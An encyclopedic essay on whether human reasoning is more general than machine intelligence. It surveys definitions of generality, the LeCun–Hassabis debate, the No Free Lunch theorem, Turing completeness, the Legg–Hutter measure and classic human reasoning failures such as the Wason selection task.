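# Is human reasoning general in a way that machine intelligence is not?

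## What is the dispute about, and what does "general" mean?

General intelligence is the ability to do or learn many different kinds of task, and human beings are the standard example. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ, but researchers usually mean a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level, so they judge machines by how far they fall short of people. Some researchers object that human reasoning is itself specialised and full of errors, and that people look general partly because people chose the tasks used for the comparison. Others reply that a person can tackle almost any new problem in a way that machines still can't.

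The argument tends to start from a machine's mistake. In early 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, and several other models of the time did recommend driving. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes the long discussion that the post set off on the forum Hacker News. Critics there argued that the programs behind chatbots can't infer the unstated conditions that people take for granted. Some connected the mistake with the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how a machine could work out which of countless unstated facts matter to a task. The defenders' most common reply was "Humans would fail this too", according to *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI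 models* (Wunderlich, 2026).

The same exchange had taken place before over other puzzles. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued that the silly mistakes of earlier models showed they lacked common sense. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander responded by asking a five-year-old Marcus's test questions. Marcus later wrote about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Eight discs take at least 255 moves. In Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Marcus treated language models' failure on such puzzles as evidence that they were far from AGI, but conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight discs.

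### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system handles one kind of task, and the classic example is a chess program. A traditional chess program works through possible moves and replies as far ahead as time allows, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent plays well. IBM's Deep Blue, which worked this way, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the program and what its builders had learned carried over only to similar board games.

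Before then, many people had expected a chess champion to need the whole of human reason. This was a fair expectation, because in people chess more or less does require it. "No one is born knowing chess", as Chollet puts it, so anyone who plays well must have used some wider ability to learn the game, and could have used it to learn something else. We can't conclude the same from a program's skill, because the wider ability may have belonged to its engineers. It is just as hard to draw conclusions from a program's failures as we would from a person's. If an adult sincerely couldn't see why the car has to go to the car wash, we would worry about much else they do, but it is less clear what else to expect of a machine that makes the same mistake.

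Generality also differs from level of ability. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as barely articulate yet general. General intelligence does not have to be humanlike either. In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) treat the human mind as one of many possible forms of general intelligence, and expect a general machine's strengths and weaknesses to be quite different from a human's.

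### What a language model is

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer, reason and act. Prediction is a broader task than chess, because to continue a recipe or a legal argument plausibly, a program has to pick up a good deal about cooking or law as well as grammar. The model produces its answer in small pieces, and each piece joins the text from which it computes the next. Having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, a technique called chain of thought, therefore helps because the model can use the result of one step in the next. Developers now train "reasoning models" to work this way. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe the usual method, which combines curated examples of worked reasoning with practice on problems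 whose answers a computer can check, and rewards for getting them right. The developer or user can then vary how much the model writes before it answers. Many current systems also place the model inside a second program, the harness, which passes the model's requests to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and feeds back the results. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agentic language model as this combination of model and harness.

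### Three senses of "general"

Whether such a system is general depends on which of three properties "general" refers to. Breadth is how many kinds of task a mind can do well now. Learning efficiency is how much skill a mind gains on an unfamiliar task from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. Universality in principle is the ability to carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory.

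Breadth is the easiest sense to picture, as a list of tasks a system can do, but someone has to choose the tasks and decide how many are enough. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one such disagreement. Morris and colleagues had sorted systems into narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees and proposed five levels, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task in every domain. Human ability therefore defines the top of their scale. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a human standard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that they define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Some definitions combine breadth with learning, as when Morris and colleagues expect a general system to learn new skills.

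Chollet objects to equating intelligence with skill, even broad skill, because engineers can produce skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying practically unlimited training data. His example is a giant lookup table for a video game. The table records a good action for each of a very dense sample of situations, and in a new situation the system takes the action recorded for the nearest one. With enough entries it will play well, but it will be no better than before at learning anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account its initial knowledge, its experience, and how far the new situations differ from the old ones. Similarly, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that people more readily call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing a lot.

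Universality in principle comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that could, with the right instructions and an endless tape to write on, carry out any computation that any other such machine could. An ordinary laptop has the same power, apart from its finite memory. So does a person with a pencil, endless paper and endless patience, who can follow the instructions of any program by hand. For language models the written steps matter again. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the type of network behind most of these models, can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and that each further step of output extends what it can compute. Van Duijn and colleagues devote a section of their textbook to the result that transformers are Turing-complete, which is the technical term for universality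 in this sense. It is an undemanding sense in one way, because a universal machine may take longer than the age of the universe to finish, and it still needs someone or something to find the right program. (Chollet uses "universality" differently, for the ability to handle any task that one could practically tackle in our universe.)

The same minds can rank differently under these senses. Suppose a person, a chess program and a language model each receive the rules of a board game that nobody has played before. The chess program can't start because it can generate only chess moves. The language model immediately proposes a reasonable opening, drawing on what it learned about other games. The person loses the first few games and then improves. Suppose also that the person gains more from ten games than the model does.

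The model may still rank first on breadth, since it can also draft a contract in Portuguese and repair a spreadsheet, which most board-game players can't. The person ranks first on learning efficiency. The person and the model tie on universality, provided that the person has paper and the model has somewhere to store its working. The chess program ranks last on universality, though the computer that runs it would tie with them. If the new game were replaced with chess, the program would beat both because it is more skilled at chess, which is not evidence of generality.

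Even the ranking by learning efficiency depends on what counts as experience. Before playing, the model had already processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But the person had also played other games for years and had a brain that evolution had shaped. Someone who counts evolution as experience will find the person's ten games less impressive than someone who doesn't.

In Musser's article, which appeared after OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that even the early language models were general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. The AI researcher Joscha Bach denies that today's machines qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. Since Agüera y Arcas is talking about breadth and Bach mostly about learning efficiency,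 they could agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about whether they are general.

### Three claims that people run together

People can use the point that "humans fail too" to support at least three conclusions: that humans are not general, that machines are as general as humans, and that human failings excuse machine failings. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

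Researchers disagree about whether human cognition is general. Chollet calls it "general" only in a limited sense, a usage that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) treats as a contradiction in terms. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have publicly disagreed over the same point, with LeCun arguing that the human mind is specialised. Even if he is right, human reasoning could still be more general than machine intelligence, because machines might be more specialised still.

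The claim that machines are as general as humans compares the two, so testing it requires a definition of "general" and evidence about both. The claim doesn't require a low opinion of people. Agüera y Arcas can hold that language models are general without denying that humans are.

The claim about excuses concerns what a mistake is evidence of. Alexander argues for it in a comic post on Astral Codex Ten, *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, in which God appears on a podcast to defend humanity against Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition. Iblis makes the same charges against people that sceptics make against AI. He says that a man who can solve a school maths problem, but is lost when the same mathematics appears in an unfamiliar form, must be matching patterns without understanding. The serious argument is that if one foolish mistake proved that a machine can't reason, it would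 also prove that people can't. Since people can reason, one such mistake doesn't prove that a machine can't. This refutes a bad argument against machines, but it doesn't show that they reason, let alone that they are as general as we are.

Replying that people make the same mistake is sometimes a fair correction, because the critic may have assumed that they never do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus calls the observation that humans also struggle with complex problems "True! But incomplete." Marcus had argued in the earlier piece that we built calculators and computers precisely to do large, tedious problems reliably, and that AGI ought to combine that reliability with human adaptiveness. On this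 view, a typical person's failures don't excuse a machine's, because a typical person was never the right standard for a machine.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists faced the question of whether a mistake reveals a missing ability long before language models existed. They distinguish competence, what a mind is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion and under given conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers stumble. Most English speakers can't follow the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" when they first hear it, but with a pencil they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. They know the grammar but run out of working memory. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, contrasts this with an English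 speaker hearing Mandarin for the first time, who fails because they don't know the language.

Performance is an imperfect guide to competence. A student may pass an exam by cheating, or fail it because of nerves despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf use these examples to complain that researchers consider whether a language model succeeded without competence, but overlook that it may have failed despite having it. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, to avoid suggesting that a machine must "know" things as people do.

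Because any failure can be blamed on the conditions, claims of competence would be impossible to disprove unless researchers could change the conditions and test again. Firestone gives two examples with different results. Babies drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall, but this may only show poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed infants objects that seemed to float, and the infants stared longer at these than at objects resting on a surface, apparently because they expected the floating objects to fall. In the other example, researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language because his vocal tract was unsuited to speech. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the competence.

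A language model's closest equivalent to pencil and paper is room to write out its reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf describe models that fail a problem after a little computation but solve it after more. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) disputes that the distinction carries over to models. It argues that current models show no gap of the human kind, because there is no reason to expect extra time or memory to change how they handle nested sentences. This argument is about grammar, and even if it is correct, it may not hold for arithmetic.

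Whether the car wash puzzle reveals a missing competence depends on how that competence is defined. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this type of failure one of "elicitation, not competence": the model has the relevant common sense, but an eye-catching detail such as "50 meters" keeps it from using that knowledge. A critic can accept this explanation and still doubt that the model has the ability in dispute, if that ability is noticing, without a prompt, that the car's need to be at the car wash matters. Nobody seriously doubted that a chatbot could state this requirement when asked, but a model that needs the hint hasn't shown that it can notice the requirement's relevance unaided.

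## Is the human mind general or specialised?

Measuring machines against people assumes that people are a fair example of general intelligence. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, rejected that assumption on a podcast in December 2025. He said that the human mind is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but held that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that the human brain and today's large AI models both roughly fit this description.

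LeCun and Hassabis drew opposite lessons even from chess. LeCun said people are bad at it because they lack the speed and memory to search enough lines of play. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and airliners, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

In February 2026 LeCun and three colleagues set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The paper builds on arguments that Chollet made in 2019 and that the computer scientist Yampolskiy took further in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020).

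### Problems that evolution prepared us for

One of these arguments starts from Moravec's paradox, which is that tasks people find hard are often easy for computers, and vice versa. Programs mastered chess long before robots could walk reliably across a cluttered room. LeCun and his co-authors explain this by natural selection. They say walking comes easily to us because our ancestors' survival depended on it, and we wrongly assume that tasks we find easy are simple.

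Chollet gives a neater example, the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of points. When there are only a few points on a flat map, people find nearly the best route, in time roughly proportional to the number of points. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the very crude rule of always going next to the farthest unvisited point. The two tasks would be equally hard for a program that tries every route, because only the route it keeps at the end changes. The difference must therefore come from the human method, which seems to rely on vision and on brain systems that evolved for navigation. Chollet reports a similar bias in puzzles about fitting shapes together. People do very well in two dimensions, much less well in three, and can hardly cope with four.

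LeCun's own example is a thought experiment from an earlier interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Signals from neighbouring points in a scene arrive at neighbouring places in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to others nearby. LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting an infant's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres in a random but fixed pattern. The brain would still receive all the information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people do. Nobody has run this experiment, but the prediction is reasonable given how the cortex is wired.

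These examples show specialisation in a sense that matters, because people do well on one version of a problem and badly on another that contains the same information. But in all of them people work without help. A person who reads the farthest-point rule can follow it and do exactly as well as the rule. A similar approach might work for the shuffled nerve. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a scientist with a computer and recordings from the fibres could look for signals that rise and fall together and gradually work out which belong side by side. Although nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, anyone who knows Pythagoras's theorem can find its longest diagonal. If each side is 1, the diagonal is the square root of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, which is 2.

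### What people manage with tools

Chollet compares the mind with the body. Human bodies evolved for running on the East African savannah but can also climb Everest and play basketball, so they are general in a limited sense. Yet they would not survive in most of the universe, including the oceans, the surface of Venus, the atmosphere of Jupiter and interstellar space. He thinks the mind, too, can handle problems surprisingly far beyond those that shaped it but is unfit for most conceivable tasks.

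The AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also compare minds with bodies, but they see the human mind as more general. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that a peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale descends miles below the sea's surface. People have gone faster and deeper in vehicles they designed. Their ancestors didn't need to do either, so evolution can't have given them instincts for it.

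Chollet's comparison of the mind to the body has a weakness. A mind can sometimes notice what it lacks and build something to supply it, which a body can't do. People have sent working machines to every place he lists where the body would fail. But no single person could build a submarine from raw materials. Chollet allows that people become more general when they pool their efforts or use outside resources, though he thinks the gain is incremental and falls well short of universality.

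The two sides have partly been discussing different things. The tasks that count against human generality, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, are set for one person with no equipment, while the achievements that count in its favour are the work of many people with a great deal of equipment. Either is legitimate to study, but a comparison of people with machines should apply the same rule to both. It shouldn't set a person with a laptop against a language model that has no calculator, or the reverse.

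### General by definition

LeCun and his co-authors also object that the usual argument for human generality is circular. In one version, an educated adult is general because he or she can plan, move about, handle objects and think abstractly. In the other, humanity is general because people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They say both versions define "general" by what people do and then conclude that people are general. Chollet notices the same bias in intelligence tests, whose designers leave out tasks that no human could do because there would be no point in including them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that "human-level" isn't a fixed standard, since people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools.

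This is a good objection to defining general intelligence as whatever humans have, but a much weaker one to comparing how general two minds are. A person can do more of the tasks than Deep Blue can on almost any list that isn't confined to chess. Yudkowsky and Soares need only comparisons like this one. They say that generality comes in degrees and that human intelligence is not universal, and they admit that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of what makes one mind more general than another.

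LeCun and his colleagues extend their point about human standards to Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, arguing that he isn't good at chess because computers play far better. By this reasoning, a chess program stops being good once a later program beats it. When we call a player good, we are comparing them with some group of players, and "general" works in much the same way. Whether people are general depends on whether we compare them with mice, chess programs or every mind that could exist.

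LeCun also argues that we overestimate ourselves because we can't imagine tasks outside our comprehension. On the AI Podcast, he gave the example of a container of gas. We know its temperature and pressure, but these are a tiny part of the information about each molecule's position and speed. The molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that our minds can't perceive, and we would just call it heat.

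Some programs use patterns that people had missed. Yampolskiy lists programs that can tell a person's age, sex and smoking status from a photograph of the retina, or recover a password from the sound of typing. But people built these programs and discovered that the patterns existed. Anyone who gives an example of a task has conceived of it, so examples can only show that we can describe tasks we can't do unaided. Any argument that some tasks are beyond our imagination must be indirect. A monkey presumably has no concept of an electron and does not notice the gap, and we may have similar gaps.

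### The No Free Lunch theorem

LeCun and his co-authors also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, any two methods of searching for a solution do equally well on average across all possible problems. A method that does better than blind search on some problems must do worse on others, so no method can be the best for everything. If a mind is good at some things, that must be because its methods suit them.

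The same reasoning applies to learning. Suppose mushrooms differ only in whether they are red or not, spotted or not, and tall or short, which gives eight kinds. A forager has learned that three of the red kinds are poisonous and that all four of the other kinds are safe. The remaining kind is red, so the sensible guess is that it is poisonous too. But there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules for which kinds are poisonous, and exactly two of them fit what the forager has seen, one in which the eighth kind is poisonous and one in which it is safe. If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, the forager would do no better by following the pattern than by tossing a coin or always betting against the pattern.

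The example depends on the assumption that every rule is equally likely, and so does the theorem, as Chollet points out. That assumption is false in our universe. Red mushrooms tend to resemble one another because they share ancestors and chemistry, and most of the world has regularities of this sort. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that neural networks succeed partly because the laws of physics favour simple patterns. The Poggio Lab at MIT makes the related point that any function a computer can work out efficiently must break down into layers of small steps, each with only a few inputs. A mind that expects such structure is specialised in the theorem's sense, but its specialism would include nearly every problem anyone could hope to solve.

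Chollet also concludes from the theorem that nobody can learn from data without assuming something about it. People start life assuming, for example, that objects don't vanish when out of sight. He regards these assumptions as the source of our ability to learn rather than as defects in our generality. Machines need assumptions too. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them, but the procedure for choosing would itself be an algorithm, so the theorem would apply to the whole collection.

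LeCun and his co-authors restate the theorem as a claim about resources: a system that spends its limited energy on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads it over infinitely many. This is a separate claim, since the theorem has nothing to do with energy. It is plausible for tasks that have nothing in common, but when tasks are related, work on one can help with another. They accept this, but note that tasks can also interfere with each other. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in favour of breadth. The first program to beat the best human Go players led to a variant that also broke records in chess, and the same algorithm learned to play Atari video games. A fairly general method had overtaken programs that engineers had been tuning for chess for decades. LeCun's side could reply that DeepMind trained the method afresh on each game, so each finished player was a specialist.

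The paper concludes that researchers should give up general intelligence as a goal and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". It defines this as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. It proposes measuring this intelligence by how quickly a system learns new skills. It predicts that progress will come from many specialised systems, and that an AI built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either.

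The proposal improves on a fixed checklist of skills and emphasises learning, as Chollet's measure does. But many people already use "AGI" to mean an intelligence that could learn to outdo us at everything we do. The definition also still uses human abilities as a reference point, which its authors dislike in other definitions, and it leaves open who decides which tasks are useful. If one system contained a specialist for every task and sent each problem to the right one, LeCun would count it as a success for specialisation, while most users would probably call it general.

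### Counting every possible rule

On the AI Podcast, LeCun gave what he called a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" that people are specialised. His argument is based on the number of yes/no rules that a mind might have to learn, such as whether a picture contains a cat. If a rule has n inputs, each of which is on or off, the inputs have 2^n combinations. The rule gives a yes or a no for each combination, so there are 2^(2^n) different rules. Two inputs allow 16 rules, three allow 256, and five allow more than four billion.

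Writing down an arbitrary rule takes a table with one bit for each combination of inputs. For 50 inputs, that is 2^50 bits, or about 140 terabytes. Some rules have much shorter descriptions, such as "yes if an odd number of inputs are on". But there are far fewer short descriptions than rules, so fewer than one rule in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than its full table. Each extra input doubles the size of the table, and with 300 inputs it would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

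LeCun applied the argument to the million fibres of one optic nerve. In the transcript he says that there are 2^1,000,000 possible rules, but that is the number of input combinations. The number of rules is 2^(2^1,000,000). The first number has 301,030 digits, and just writing down how many digits the second has would take 301,030 digits. The correction strengthens his case, as would a more realistic picture of the nerve, whose fibres vary in how fast they fire rather than being simply on or off. He is certainly right that the visual cortex can compute only a minute fraction of these rules.

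But the same is true of every physical machine. A device with B bits of memory has at most 2^B possible states, so it can represent at most 2^B rules. A brain, a laptop and the largest data centre in the world all have far fewer than 2^1,000,000 bits, so the share of the rules that any of them can represent is zero to more decimal places than anyone could write down. The argument therefore can't show that people are more specialised than computers, or even distinguish people from fruit flies. The rules they can't represent are also not much of a loss, because nearly all of them are tables of random answers that contain nothing to understand and can only be memorised.

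People and computers do differ when the tables are small enough for a computer to store. Yampolskiy suggests proving that a task is beyond human learning by estimating how fast people learn and showing that 120 years would not be enough. By this test, a random rule with 32 inputs is beyond us. Its table has about 4.3 billion entries, and a person who memorised one every second without sleeping would need 136 years. A phone can hold the whole table in about half a gigabyte. So computers can store more unstructured information than we can, but Chollet's lookup table does only that, and it learns nothing beyond its entries.

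Yampolskiy's definition of generality has a similar problem. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and people fail this test because some things can be learned only by machines. But no finite machine would pass either, because another with more memory could learn a longer table. Yampolskiy equates AGI with superintelligence, and his definition makes more sense as a description of an ideal.

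### Turing completeness and universal explainers

Hassabis's defence relies on universality in principle, or Turing completeness. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on aligning AI with human values, applies this argument to people. It argues that we can model any mathematical object, and that we deal with complicated ones by grouping their parts, as when a chess player sees a series of moves as a single strategy. When a system is too complex to hold in the mind at once, we can extend our memory with pen and paper. On this view our limits are a matter of quantity, and people can in principle understand any system.

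Even very simple systems can be Turing complete, however, as the essay concedes. One example is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. The whole rule fits in a table of eight lines. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that one such rule, Rule 110, can carry out any computation if someone sets up the starting row correctly. Nobody would say that the row of cells has general intelligence. The essay also denies that language models are generally intelligent, even though they too are Turing complete when they have somewhere to store their working. Its notion of general intelligence therefore also requires the ability to develop new concepts when the old ones are not enough.

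Time also limits what people can compute. A person who performed one step of a program every second would take nearly 32 years to do what a simple processor can do in one second. LeCun and his co-authors doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, but say it would make little difference if they were, because with finite memory, time and attention we can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. They are right about that fraction, but computers can also handle only a tiny fraction. Like the counting argument, universality in principle makes people and laptops equally general.

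The physicist David Deutsch holds that a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical object in as much detail as we like, given enough time and memory. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he writes that this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. The brain is a physical object, so on this view some program could do whatever the brain does, and AGI must be possible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which defends the view that AGI is impossible, replies that the argument establishes nothing. That seems too strong if the question is whether a suitable program could exist. But the argument doesn't help anyone find such a program or show whether any existing machine is running one.

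Deutsch also argues, in *The Beginning of Infinity*, that people are "universal explainers", meaning that a person could come to understand anything that can be explained. On this view, a machine might think faster than we do or remember more, but it could not understand anything that we never could. His claim doesn't follow from the universality of computers, because the same laptop can run a payroll or simulate a physicist, depending on its program. If people are universal explainers, it must be because of how they think, and a proof about hardware can't establish that.

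On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether every person could explain what the cleverest people can. Patel mentioned a survey that put more than a fifth of Americans in the lowest literacy class, unable to do such things as add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. A defender of Deutsch could say that they have the capacity but not the education or the interest. That may be true of many of them, but it is very hard to test. It also implies that knowing someone is a universal explainer does little to help us predict what they will ever manage to explain.

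Readers of the forum LessWrong raised two other objections in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. One argued that we would feel universal whether we were or not, because we could never think of the ideas that were beyond us. The other argued that a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind, and that a theory requiring more memory than any person will ever have is in practice beyond us.

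### Legg and Hutter's measure

The "universal intelligence" that Hassabis contrasted with the general kind has an exact definition. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring any agent, human or machine, by how well it would do across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing actions based on its experience so far. An environment, μ (mu), is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. E contains every environment that a computer program could run, with the rewards scaled so that their total is never more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest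 program that would produce it. Σ means "add up the results", and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's final score.

The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it can't score well overall without learning. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is each environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit in the environment's program. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

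Because of this weighting, the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply. The theorem requires that for every world in which a pattern continues, there is an equally likely world in which it breaks. An environment in which a light flashes on and off forever has a very short program. If the light stops flashing at some arbitrary moment, the program must also specify that moment, and the extra bits reduce the environment's weight. An agent that expects patterns to continue will therefore do better on average than one that expects them to break. Legg and Hutter could not have used equal weights anyway, because the total over infinitely many environments would be infinite.

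Nobody can work out an agent's exact score on this measure, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The weight given to each environment also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment and would count for a lot. Chollet rejects the idea of a single absolute scale. He argues that any test of intelligence needs a definite range of tasks, and that the tasks that matter to humans are the only range we currently know how to assess.

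LeCun and his co-authors call the definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. This is a reason not to make a perfect score the goal of research, but the scale can still rank imperfect agents. People and language models would both score far below the maximum. Yampolskiy guessed in 2020 that a system combining all the AI programs of the day would already outscore any individual person. He may have been right, but nobody can calculate either score.

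### How much of the quarrel is verbal?

LeCun and Hassabis disagree about little once their claims are stated separately and without the word "general", which suggests that their dispute is mostly about words. Both accept that people can learn many things that evolution did not prepare them for, though neither thinks that people can do well at every conceivable task. LeCun and his co-authors even call the range of things people can learn "incredible". The two men differ over whether a brain is roughly a Turing machine, but LeCun and his co-authors say that the answer wouldn't affect their argument.

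A commenter in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes that LeCun denies that AGI exists, yet expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which most people would call AGI. LeCun told the AI Podcast that he was happy with the phrase "human-level intelligence".

LeCun and his co-authors reply that the words used to name a field's goal matter. If researchers believe humans are general, they may set out to imitate humans and neglect useful abilities that no human has. This is a fair concern, and it points to a practical disagreement about whether to build one broad system or many narrow ones. Engineers can settle that disagreement by building both and comparing the results.

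People are worse at finding long routes than short ones, whether we call their minds general or specialised, and psychologists have found many similar weaknesses in the laboratory. Deutsch's claim also doesn't depend on which word we use, because it would be false if there were even one truth that no human could ever understand.

### Are some truths closed to human minds?

The philosopher Colin McGinn believes that there is a truth human minds can't grasp. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. McGinn argues that our minds are closed to whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. He thinks this property is an ordinary part of nature, but that the way we have to form concepts prevents us from ever reaching the right concept of it, which is why the problem seems so hard to us.

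If McGinn is right, unlimited pen and paper would not help us understand consciousness, because we lack a concept rather than memory. Turing completeness guarantees that a person could, in principle, carry out by hand every step of a program that simulated a cleverer mind, and even write down that mind's theory of consciousness, but the person might still not understand it.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn conflates two kinds of limit. We might be unable to represent the true theory at all, or we might be able to state and use it but never find it intuitive. McGinn needs to show the first, but they argue that his reasons support only the second. Physicists, for example, use quantum mechanics with great accuracy although none of them can picture what it describes, and few people would say that the theory is closed to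 the human mind.

The reply undermines McGinn's argument without showing that every truth is open to us. Better evidence for his view could come from a machine. Suppose a machine produced a theory of consciousness that made correct predictions, but the best scientists couldn't follow it after years of study and all the explanation the machine could offer. Even then, we would have to check whether the theory was closed to us in McGinn's sense or just too long for anyone to get through in a lifetime.

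## How, and how often, does human reasoning fail?

The best-known failures of human reasoning come from short problems that psychologists have collected since the 1960s. Most educated adults get these problems wrong, although nearly everyone can follow the answer once somebody explains it. How much the mistakes count against human generality depends on whether people lack the ability to reason correctly (a failure of competence) or have it but fail to apply it (a failure of performance). Psychologists have tried to find out by varying the wording and content of the problems, the rewards for correct answers, and whether people work alone or with others.

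### Wason's four cards

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the most famous of these problems. Each of the four cards below has a letter on one side and a number on the other.

Someone claims that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Which of these four cards would you have to turn over to find out whether the claim is true of them?

The answer is D and 7. The claim is false if the D has any number but 3 on its back, or if the 7 has a D on its back. The K doesn't matter because the claim is only about cards with a D. The 3 doesn't matter either, because the claim allows other letters to be paired with a 3, so no letter on its back would make the claim false.

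Most people choose D and 3, or D alone. Wason and Shapiro (1971), in *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem*, combined four earlier experiments in which only 5 of 128 students had chosen the right pair. They then had 24 students practise on 24 cards with a similar rule. The students either turned each card over or named something on its back that would make the rule true or false, and the experimenters corrected them when they were wrong about what broke the rule. Only 7 of the 24 then solved the problem. Some people stuck to their answer even after seeing what was wrong with it. One participant, quoted in Nautilus, told Wason "I feel very unhappy about my original choice" but would have made the same choice again.

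Changing the task's content worked better. Wason and Shapiro gave 16 students the usual version with letters and numbers, and gave another 16 a version with a claim about the experimenter's travels: every time she goes to Manchester, she goes by car. The cards in the travel version showed Manchester, Leeds, car and train. Ten students in that group correctly chose Manchester and train, while two in the other solved the abstract version.

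That result now looks too good. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and found that everyday content of this kind raised the share of correct answers only from 19% to 29%. Even these figures are too high, because they exclude everyone whose answer was not one of the four that researchers usually report. In one large experiment they reanalysed, about 6% of all 351 participants answered correctly.

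Rules about what people are allowed to do make much more difference. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to enforce a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Four cards, each standing for a drinker, showed a beer, a Coke, the age 22 and the age 16. About three-quarters of the participants correctly chose to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Across the pooled experiments, 64% of answers to problems of this type were correct, using the same method of counting, which makes performance look better than it is.

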